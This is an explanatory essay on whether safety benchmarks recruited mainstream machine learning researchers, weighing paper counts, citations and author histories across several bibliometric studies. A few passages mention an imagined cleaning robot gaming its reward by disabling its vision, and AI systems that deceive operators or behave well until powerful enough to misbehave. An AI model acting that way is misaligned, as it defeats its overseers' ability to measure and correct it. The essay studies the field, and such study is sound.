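# Did benchmarks draw mainstream machine learning researchers into AI safety? The evidence from papers, citations, authors and events

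## The claim that benchmarks would bring machine learning researchers into safety

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse or goals their designers never intended. The field was small in its early years, and many of its members worried most about existential risk, the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They had trouble interesting the much larger community of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. From about 2021, some safety researchers argued that if they posed safety problems as benchmarks, meaning fixed tests with an agreed score, machine learning researchers would work on them for the same reasons they work on other problems, without first being persuaded that AI might end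 in catastrophe.

### Why machine learning gathers around benchmarks

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a full benchmark: a problem to learn, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A model's score is the share of evaluation images whose digit it names correctly. Researchers tried out new techniques on MNIST for some years, but current methods reach about 99.87% and the field now regards it as solved. Some benchmarks lack a leaderboard or a training set, but a fixed test and an agreed score are enough to compare methods.

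Benchmarking owes a good deal to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which paid for much early AI work and got less than researchers had promised. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, DARPA wanted a way to tell whether its money was producing progress, and it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Under this framework, the agency set specific problems instead of grand aims, made the data for them public, and judged each system on examples that its builders had not seen. Researchers later used the same arrangement to judge one another's work, and the case for a new method now rests largely on whether it beats the best existing score.

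Hardt (2024), in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, called benchmarks the keystone that holds the machine learning community together. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes competition for leaderboard places as the main way the field has advanced. Benchmarks attract individual researchers because they supply data that would be expensive to collect, define in advance what counts as a result, and give reviewers a number to compare with earlier ones.

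In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analysis to trace how benchmarking narrowed AI research. Where prestigious publication depends on a record score, they wrote in a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Researchers who chase scores might chase a safety score as readily as any other, but this caution also gives them a reason to prefer benchmarks with established prestige over a new safety benchmark.

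### Three safety problems with a score

Three kinds of benchmark-framed safety problem, meaning a safety concern posed as a task with a benchmark, make the claim concrete.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay correct on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model get them wrong. Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph as a dog. An attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model now labels the photograph as an ostrich. In the usual benchmark, the attacker may add to an image *x* any change *δ* whose size ‖*δ*‖ is at most *ε*. The model *f* passes on that image only if *f*(*x* + *δ*) equals the correct label *y* for every such change. The score is the share of test images on which the model passes. Researchers usually can't try every allowed change, so they run the strongest attacks they have, and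 the score may overstate the model's robustness.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input is unlike the data a model was trained on. A digit classifier given the letter B will typically label it "8", sometimes with high confidence, because it has no label for images that aren't digits. Researchers build a benchmark by mixing familiar images with images from a different dataset. The detector then rates how unusual each image is. A common metric is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

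Truthfulness datasets test whether a language model gives true answers to questions. TruthfulQA, the best known, focuses on questions that many people get wrong. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through your digestive system, but a model trained on human writing may repeat the folk belief that a watermelon will grow in your stomach.

### The appeal to the field

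Efforts to give machine learning researchers workable safety problems predate the enthusiasm for safety benchmarks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems concerning accidents and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It can only occasionally ask people whether an object is rubbish, so it has to guess well otherwise. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping strategies. Habits that worked in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, a problem the paper called distributional shift. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection would help with this last problem.

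"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was an appeal from inside the field, written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. It sought problems "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each, but did not supply a dataset or a leaderboard.

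*Concrete Problems* also acknowledged a sizable body of earlier work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but found much less on side effects and reward hacking (a system collecting its reward by a trick its designers did not want). So from the beginning, "safety" covered some research that machine learning researchers were already doing and some that they were hardly doing. A robustness paper from 2018 might have been influenced by *Concrete Problems*, or it might simply continue a line of work that *Concrete Problems* had reviewed.

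Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made the appeal more systematically. It divided the subject into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend) and what it called external safety, such as defence against cyberattacks. For each area it gave a motivation and a list of things a researcher could start on. It called for new benchmarks to stress-test systems with extreme and unusual events, and it included passages on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection (the family to which OOD detection belongs) and truthful outputs. Some of the open problems must have looked inviting. The paper noted, for example, that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise as abnormal.

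In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem by importance, tractability and neglect. They gave adversarial robustness the lowest possible rating for neglect, which they reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Anomaly detection and the category that included truthfulness fell in the middle. Researchers were therefore already working on all three in 2021, and adversarial robustness was popular before the paper's call for work on it. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that newcomers might be more useful on popular, "shovel-ready" problems than on ones where the basic concepts were still unclear.

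The paper barely discusses recruitment. Dan Hendrycks, its lead author, explained the strategy in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest that people already in AI safety read. He wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety problems, because he thought the problems needed thousands of people and the existing safety community was far too small. He did not expect "alignment philosophy arguments" to attract them, so he planned to use interesting problems and try to make work on safer systems prestigious. He thought research that concerned only artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was a nonstarter for most academics.

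The paper therefore leaves out the term AGI, and either hints at existential risk or refers to "permanent catastrophe". In the newsletter, Hendrycks gave the reasons the paper had left implicit. He argued that a powerful system will exploit any flaw in the measure of success it is given, so the measure has to withstand adversaries. Anomaly detectors might catch AI systems that deceive their operators. Honest models would make it harder for an AI to behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. The paper was written so that a reader could take up any of these problems without having met those arguments. Hendrycks repeated the point in 2022 in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of online posts for readers who did care about existential risk. He wrote that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to the full discussion.

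Work on honest AI was then new, but the same sequence called it "a very easy sell" to machine learning researchers, and Hendrycks expected the area to become less neglected soon. He used "honest" narrowly, for a model that asserts only what it internally represents as true. In his account, truthfulness usually also involves having correct beliefs, and making a model's beliefs more accurate is ordinary capabilities work. A researcher who raises a model's score on a truthfulness dataset may therefore only have made the model better informed.

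The fullest statement of why benchmarks in particular would attract researchers is the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drafted in 2022. They held that formalising safety goals into benchmarks would be "crucial to capturing the attention of researchers". Most of the piece is practical advice on designing benchmarks. The test set should normally have at least a few thousand examples, so that a 1% improvement is visible. Results should be reduced to one number if possible, on a scale with a clear floor and ceiling. Existing models should score badly, since a researcher who sees 90% will assume there is little left to do, and the benchmark's creators should show that at least one new method beats a trivial one. They advised against combining, for example, vision, language and robotics in one test, because few people have all the skills, and against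 relying on human judges, who are slow to arrange and expensive.

Hendrycks had built several widely used benchmarks and the main baseline method for OOD detection, which gives this advice some authority but gave him a stake in the importance of benchmarks. The advice also narrows the recruitment claim. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that a single defect could keep a benchmark from being used, and that researchers prefer benchmarks that others already use. On their view, most benchmarks would attract few people and a few might attract very many. One unpopular safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and a very popular one does little to show that the method works in general.

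Hendrycks's target of one third counts people who work on safety problems, whatever they believe about catastrophe. That seems reasonable if the aim is to solve those problems, but the count can also rise when a robustness researcher starts describing her work as safety without changing it.

### Four explanations for growth

Suppose that papers on a benchmark-framed safety problem become much more common. At least four things could be responsible, separately or together.

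Growth in research on a safety problem after a benchmark appears could have four explanations. The first is recruitment, which the advocates hoped for. In this case the benchmark draws in entrants, meaning authors who publish on a safety problem for the first time after publishing on other topics. The claim concerns mainstream machine learning researchers, who publish at the general conferences and have no earlier tie to the safety ecosystem (the organisations, training programmes and funders that exist specifically to support AI safety work). The second is relabelling, where researchers describe as safety work something they were already doing or would have done anyway. The third is the growth of the whole field, since machine learning has expanded enormously and nearly every topic in it has expanded too. The fourth is an outside cause, most obviously the spread of chatbots after OpenAI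 released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made false or harmful answers a commercial problem as well as a research one.

These explanations lead to different expectations about when the papers appear, who writes them and what they cite.

| If the cause is | Timing | Authors | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Papers rise soon after the benchmark appears, and faster than machine learning as a whole | Many entrants, mostly without earlier ties to the safety ecosystem | New papers report scores on the benchmark and cite the work that introduced it |
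| Relabelling | The research predates the benchmark or the appeal, and only the safety vocabulary is new | Largely the people who were already publishing on the problem | Reference lists still lead back to the older literature |
| Growth of the whole field | Papers rise at the same rate as all machine learning papers | More authors of every kind, with entrants no commoner than in other topics | The same pattern as before, with more papers in it |
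| An outside cause | Papers rise after the outside event, on problems with and without benchmarks | Entrants come mainly from the areas that the event affected | Papers cite the new systems as their motivation, and benchmarks mainly as tools |

Growth of the whole field is the easiest explanation to check. It implies that papers on the problem stay a roughly constant share of all machine learning papers each year. Suppose the field grows from 10,000 papers a year to 20,000 while papers on OOD detection grow from 100 to 400. Growth in step with the field would account for 200 of the 400. The other 200 would need another explanation, which this calculation can't identify.

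Author histories partly help with the remainder. They can distinguish people who have worked on a problem for a decade from newcomers, and can identify students with no earlier record, who don't count as entrants because they are new to research altogether. Citations are weaker evidence than they look, because once a benchmark becomes standard, reviewers expect everyone to report a score on it, including those who were studying the problem before the benchmark existed. Recruits also can't be expected to cite arguments about catastrophic risk, since *Unsolved Problems* deliberately keeps such arguments in the background. A citation map, which uses a computer to group papers that cite one another heavily, might therefore put a recruit's papers with those of a longtime researcher whose work has only been relabelled as safety.

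It is particularly hard to tell from dates whether benchmarks or the chatbot boom drew researchers into safety. ChatGPT came out little more than a year after *Unsolved Problems*, and papers take months to get from an idea to a conference. The problem is worst for truthfulness datasets, since TruthfulQA also dates from 2021. Adversarial robustness and OOD detection had benchmarks well before chatbots were popular, so the boom cannot explain their early growth. For the later years, a comparison with safety problems that had no good benchmark would be more informative than another count of work on problems that had one.

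Even when a researcher is clearly an entrant, we may not know what she would have worked on if the benchmark had not existed. For example, a researcher who has spent years on image classification might find the leaderboards crowded and move to OOD detection when a convenient benchmark appears. She is an entrant by any definition. Without the benchmark, she might have stayed in image classification, moved to some other robustness problem, or taken up OOD detection a year later with her own dataset, and her publication record is consistent with all three possibilities.

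## Counts of safety papers across machine learning

The whole field has grown steeply, so any rise in safety papers has to be set against that. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the underlying growth is a little less than the tenfold this suggests.)

Two large-scale projects have measured safety's share of research papers, and their results appear to conflict. A 2026 tracker shows that safety's share of accepted conference papers rose 25-fold in seven years. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts far more safety papers but estimates that they make up only about 2% of AI research, the same share as in its previous edition.

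### Three conferences, abstract by abstract

The tracker's makers took all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general machine learning conferences. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Each safety paper was then assigned to one of 17 subdomains and scored on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it dealt with safety. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

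| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place when they were published. This should not distort the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have similar shares, but the year's final number of safety papers will be higher than 999.

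From 2019 to 2026, the number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 to 999, while the total number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold, from 2,701 to 11,979. Safety's share of accepted papers therefore rose 25-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers, so growth of the whole field accounts for roughly 31 of the 990 safety papers added.

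The 25-fold figure is sensitive to small errors, though, because it starts from nine papers. If the classifier missed nine other papers from 2019, the rise would be about half as large. The share rose about 12-fold from 2020 and about 9-fold from 2022. These increases are still very large and are probably a better guide to the scale of the change.

The last three years in the table account for 2,113 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 91%. The sharpest proportional increase was between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 101 to 370 while accepted papers overall rose by about a third. If safety papers had kept their 2023 share of accepted papers, there would have been about 136 in 2024, or about 234 fewer than there were. That share has kept rising by about two percentage points a year since. It had risen by less than one point between 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues made their appeal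 in *Unsolved Problems*, and 2023. Yearly totals cannot show what caused the 2024 jump.

A separate count makes it unlikely that the rise is a quirk of one classifier. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares where researchers publish on safety and on racial harm, found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The tracker, which covers a different set of conferences, has 0.7% and 6.1% for the same years. *Whose Safety?* also counted papers on AI ethics, which rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers. Ethics papers thus grew roughly in step with the field, while papers on safety in the narrow sense grew much faster.

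In the same count, 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream venues and only 63 papers appeared at three conferences devoted to ethics. General conferences therefore accept safety work, but mainstream researchers didn't necessarily write it, since people at safety organisations also submit to NeurIPS. However, only about a quarter of the tracker's papers had a detected tie to a safety organisation or funder.

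The subdomain totals give an idea of what the tracker counts as safety.

| Subdomain | Papers, 2019–2026 | Subdomain | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
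| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained model, makes up 28% of the papers, and alignment training makes up another 20%. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find ways to make it misbehave, and scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Adversarial robustness, with 13% of the papers, is the only one of the three benchmark-framed problems described earlier with its own subdomain.

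Safety papers were most concentrated on adversarial robustness, a benchmark-framed problem, from 2020 to 2022, when it was the largest subdomain. But the tracker has only 105 safety papers in total for those three years. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, just before the steepest growth, and was the largest subdomain while the safety class became large. Interpretability has never had a standard leaderboard like those for adversarial robustness.

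The tracker covers only accepted main-conference papers, so it omits the workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts where a good deal of safety research appears. That gap is serious for measuring the whole safety field but much less serious here, because a researcher recruited from mainstream machine learning would presumably keep submitting to the same conferences.

### ETO's broader count

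ETO estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and that annual output grew 312%, to slightly more than four times its 2018 level, with an especially big jump in 2023. Other parts of AI have also grown quickly. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports growth of 213% in research on AI and medicine and 886% in research on large language models, both from 2019 to 2024.

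The articles come from a database of more than 280 million scholarly works, including journal articles, preprints and conference papers. The safety figures cover articles with English titles or abstracts. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job with little harm when people use them outside the laboratory. This includes robustness to adversarial examples, noisy data and changes in the data, as well as explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring, testing of deployed systems, and research on how people and AI systems work together. The definition excludes most work on privacy and most general improvements in accuracy. It also excludes research agendas, so neither *Concrete Problems* nor *Unsolved Problems* would ordinarily count.

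ETO's *Documentation* explains how staff turned this definition into a count. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these, and 75% of their labels matched the staff's. Staff then wrote 83 rough rules, most based on keywords, venues or publication years. They used the rules to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained a statistical model on that set.

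The model's precision was 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles it flagged were not safety research by the staff's own labels. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 of every 100 safety articles. These errors partly cancel in a total. If the same rates held across the database, about 33,000 of the 45,000 flagged articles would be safety research, and the true total would be about 41,000. But the staff had picked articles to label that might concern safety, so safety papers were probably much more common among them than in AI research as a whole. When safety papers are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the flagged articles, so the model's precision across the database is probably lower than 73%.

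The tracker's makers have published their classifier's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check individual decisions, but they report no comparable error rates in their write-up. The classifier flagged only nine papers from 2019, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than 0.3% of that year's papers. Its error rate may be higher for recent papers, since many more of them discuss language models in terms that resemble safety research.

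### Why one share soars and the other looks flat

Much of the disagreement arises because ETO's 2% is an average over six years, while the tracker gives a figure for each year. ETO's previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2%, but for 2017 to 2022. The two periods share five of their six years, so their averages could hardly differ much.

The tracker's own figures, pooled in the same way, also round to "about 2%". From 2019 to 2024 the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were on safety. This average hides a more than 12-fold rise in the yearly share over those years.

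Safety's yearly share of AI research also rose in the Observatory's data. Safety output grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, to a little over four times its starting level, while ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole "more than doubled". Safety's share therefore rose by up to about twofold.

In the newer data, for 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with a Chinese author as 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. Safety would then be about 3% of AI research. The earlier edition's rounded totals, 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million, already work out at 2.5%, so these figures are weak evidence of an increase from 2% to 3%. The underlying database also changed between editions.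 ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes new methods for assigning authors to countries and the loss of a commercial source, which removed about 7% of publications, though ETO found little effect on its aggregate figures.

Growth rates within the new edition are safer to compare. Nine countries appear in the main country lists for both AI safety and AI as a whole. The last column below shows the ratio of the two growth factors for each country.

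| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles, 2019–2024 | Implied change in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 1.2-fold |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 1.5-fold |
| Italy | 176% | 70% | 1.6-fold |
| Canada | 137% | 43% | 1.7-fold |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 1.7-fold |
| France | 109% | 11% | 1.9-fold |
| Japan | 130% | 14% | 2.0-fold |
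| China | 365% | 119% | 2.1-fold |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1-fold |

Safety's share rose in all nine, so growth of the whole field does not fully explain the increase in safety papers, even under the broad definition. But outside India the share rose about twofold at most, compared with 12-fold in the tracker over the same years. Differences in definition, venue and classifier probably all contribute to the remaining gap, which averaging cannot explain.

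How safety is defined seems to matter most. The broad definition includes explainability, bias and robustness to noisy data, which many people were already working on in 2018. If growth was steady, a total of 45,000 articles and a fourfold rise would imply about 3,300 safety articles in 2018. A hundredfold rise from that base would have required 330,000 articles a year. The tracker counts a narrow class that was almost empty at the start, so a few hundred papers were enough to multiply it many times over.

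The shares also cover different kinds of research. Nearly 200,000 of the AI articles from 2019 to 2024 concern medicine, and the State Grid Corporation of China is among the ten companies that publish the most AI research. Much of this is applied work that trends at NeurIPS may have little effect on. The mix of countries also lowers the worldwide share. By ETO's figures, safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors, but 1.5% of those with Chinese authors and 1.2% of those with Indian authors, and AI output has grown fastest in China and India.

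Classifier errors can also make a trend look weaker than it is. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of AI articles every year while real safety research grows from 0.5% of the field to 2%. The measured share rises from about 1% to about 2.5%, so a fourfold increase looks like a 2.5-fold one. The Observatory's use of publication year as a clue might instead exaggerate growth, if its rules made recent articles more likely to be classified as safety research.

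### How far the definition moves the total

Smaller reviews show that the total can be almost anything, depending on the definition of safety. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched databases for keywords covering fields from explainability to AI policy, adjusting the searches until about 90% of the results in its samples were relevant. It covered work published up to 2019, and the keyword "machine learning" alone appeared on 3,052 of the documents it found. By contrast, the tracker's safety class has nine papers for 2019. The review's leading journal for technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common techniques included fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Few people at a safety organisation would recognise this as their field.

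For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers that mention safety, robustness or alignment, and added papers by following references from 11 influential works. From these 2,783 candidates, they dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not state a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow domain. They kept 383, about one in seven. The motive requirement is especially relevant here because whether a paper on noisy data qualifies depends partly on how its authors introduced it.

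A year later, the same two researchers used 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers to map how the two literatures relate (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). Neither the 1,780 safety papers nor the earlier 383 were meant as a census, so the difference doesn't show that safety research more than quadrupled.

*i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* used citations to find safety papers. Its compiler, a newcomer to the field, had the language model Claude gather about 350 safety papers, then collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude kept about 3,000 of those, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000. It includes preprints, which helps explain why it has more papers than the tracker. The compiler acknowledged that the choice of starting papers biased the selection.

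The share of safety papers also depends on which papers it is measured against. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered only research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) from leading companies and universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, it classed 438 of 3,140 university papers (14%) and 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%) as "safety and reliability". Safety is a small part of AI research as a whole but a fairly large part of what prominent institutions publish about generative AI.

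### Where benchmark papers fall in the counts

The tracker assigns each paper to only one class, and this rule matters most for the claim about benchmarks. A paper that tests language models on TruthfulQA fits best under truthfulness, reliability and explainability, and if the classifier puts it there, it doesn't count toward the 8.3%. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has no subdomain of its own, and most papers on it presumably count as reliability. The headline share may therefore omit much of the work that advocates of benchmarks hoped to encourage.

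Even most adversarial robustness papers seem to fall outside the safety class. Hendrycks and colleagues placed robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences in 2021. For that year, the tracker lists 31 safety papers on all subjects, out of 4,674 accepted. A topic that popular is very unlikely to have produced so few papers. The classifier probably labeled most robustness papers as reliability or general capabilities research, and counted as safety only those whose abstracts mentioned the risks it screened for.

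This makes the trend ambiguous as well as the total. For example, a researcher who spent years defending image classifiers against altered pictures may now defend chatbots against hostile prompts, and the key term in her abstracts may have changed from "robustness" to "misalignment". The tracker may then show her as a new source of safety papers, although her subject has changed less than her vocabulary. Some of the 25-fold rise could be relabelling of this kind, but a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can't measure how much.

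Adding the truthfulness and reliability class back in would show whether the combined share also rises. The tracker's published tables give yearly totals only for the safety class, but its makers have released their data and code, so other researchers could calculate the missing yearly totals.

In the meantime, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, offers some indirect evidence. It counted 992 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 28.8%. Over the same year, the tracker's safety class grew by 266%, and all accepted papers at its three conferences grew by 35%. Responsible AI is a much wider category than safety, and the framework in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) includes fairness, privacy, robustness and truthfulness. The conferences may not match the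 tracker's, and the total could hide rapid growth in truthfulness papers if other topics declined. But the wider category appears to have grown no faster than the field in the same year that the safety class grew rapidly. If benchmark-framed problems had been drawing in large numbers of new researchers that year, one would expect some sign of it in the wider category.

The Observatory's broad definition seems more likely to capture benchmark work. It explicitly includes adversarial inputs and shifts in the data, and ETO listed OOD detection among its notable clusters of safety research. But under one of the rules of thumb that ETO staff followed when labelling articles, an article is less likely to count if it stresses performance gains on benchmarks as critical evidence of its value. This is a reasonable way to exclude routine papers on accuracy, but it could also exclude a paper that presents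 a new OOD detector and argues for it mainly by reporting a record score, which is how mainstream researchers usually present a new method.

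## Adversarial robustness: how many papers, and when they began

Adversarial robustness is the largest of the three benchmark-framed problems, and researchers have counted its papers more often than those of the other two. The conference tracker assigned only 298 papers to this problem because the tracker covered work presented as safety research. Counts that include papers regardless of how they were presented run to many thousands.

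### Eight clusters out of 42

Toner and Acharya (2022) made one such count at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They used CSET's Map of Science, which uses citations to group the world's research papers into clusters, so a paper can be in a cluster on adversarial examples without mentioning safety or any particular keyword.

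They began by taking three categories from three overviews of AI safety research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. (In reward learning, a system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback, instead of receiving a fixed objective.) They then chose keywords for each category. The robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". They left out "distributional shift" because they thought it was too common across machine learning to be useful.

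They then found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they removed clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped those where fewer than 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

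| Category | Clusters | Papers | Papers likely to be relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | about 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | about 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | about 2,500 to 2,900 |

The last column is each cluster's size multiplied by the share of its sampled papers that were relevant. That share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Reward learning has a range because Toner and Acharya give two different shares for two of its clusters.

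Robustness was also the most clear-cut category. One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on creating adversarial examples or defending against them, makes up 72% of the category. The other two robustness clusters mix adversarial examples with data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), cybersecurity, and methods of testing and verifying models. Reward learning fitted least well. Its clusters consist largely of robotics papers, and much of that work seemed to Toner and Acharya to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

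The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. The number of papers grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from about 2017, especially in the United States and China between 2018 and 2020. Interpretability grew rapidly over the same years without a standard leaderboard, so rapid growth alone doesn't show that a benchmark caused it. Toner and Acharya suggest that a 2016 European privacy law, which some lawyers read as creating a right to an explanation of automated decisions, may have encouraged interpretability research in Europe. Reward learning papers were already appearing steadily in the early 2010s, and their number grew more gradually.

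All of these papers come from a version of the map that CSET replaced in August 2021. *Unsolved Problems* came out that September with its appeal to machine learning researchers, so none of the 6,154 robustness papers can have been a response to it.

Toner and Acharya also suggested that the perceived prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems. They offered this as a hypothesis for later work, and their results support it only a little. "Safe exploration", the problem of the robot experimenting with a wet mop, was one of their keywords, but none of the final eight clusters is devoted to it. Papers on safe exploration might be scattered through clusters on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Toner and Acharya warned could happen with reward learning. Their keywords also left out "distributional shift", so their search was poorly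 suited to finding work on unfamiliar data, including OOD detection. The choice of keywords therefore explains some of the dominance of adversarial examples.

If the prestige hypothesis is right, it complicates the recruitment claim, because a popular problem with a clear score might have drawn some of its researchers from other safety problems rather than from outside the field.

### From one thousand papers to sixteen thousand

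Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*, kept a list of all papers on adversarial examples posted to arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, often before peer review. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to his reading guide (Carlini 2018), last updated in November 2019. He stopped updating the list in September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries, according to *New pages*, Waseda University's announcement that a research group in Tokyo is continuing it.

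The Waseda University group trained a classifier on the papers on Carlini's original list. The classifier scores each new paper by how closely its wording resembles that of the listed papers, and the group includes every paper that scores at least 40%. The group added 2,806 papers this way between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, bringing the combined total to 16,503.

In *The History of Adversarial AI*, a set of conference slides from a security company, Polyakov and Neelou counted more than 4,000 papers by 2021. The slides are a weak source, but their count is close to the 4,406 papers in CSET's main adversarial cluster. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Carlini mentioned more than 9,000 papers.

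| Date | Papers so far |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | more than 1,000 |
| 2021 | more than 4,000 |
| About 2024 | more than 9,000 |
| September 2025 | 13,697 |
| September 2026 | 16,503 |

The yearly rate has to be estimated from these totals. Polyakov and Neelou dated more than half of the papers they counted to the previous two years, which implies at least 1,000 papers a year around 2020. The average was about 1,700 a year from 2021 to 2024 and higher in the period leading up to September 2025. Waseda's additions since then average about 2,900 a year.

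Researchers are publishing more of these papers than ever, or close to it, but growth has slowed considerably. Annual output rose from almost nothing to at least 1,000 papers over the five or six years before 2021, and has at most roughly tripled since. The number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose 2.6-fold between 2021 and 2025, so adversarial robustness seems to have grown about as fast as machine learning as a whole since 2021, and possibly more slowly. Waseda's list shows no sign of a new surge, with 226 papers for August 2026 against a monthly average of about 244.

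The latest figure is less reliable because the method changed in September 2025. A cut-off other than 40% would have given a different total, and nobody has applied Carlini's own selection to the same months.

Other evidence on the slowdown is thinner. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use spreadsheet-like data, found that publications rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, found a fall after 2022 among 1,162 papers on attacks and defences cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy. Zhang attributes the fall to the time it takes to write and publish overviews, which means they miss recent work.

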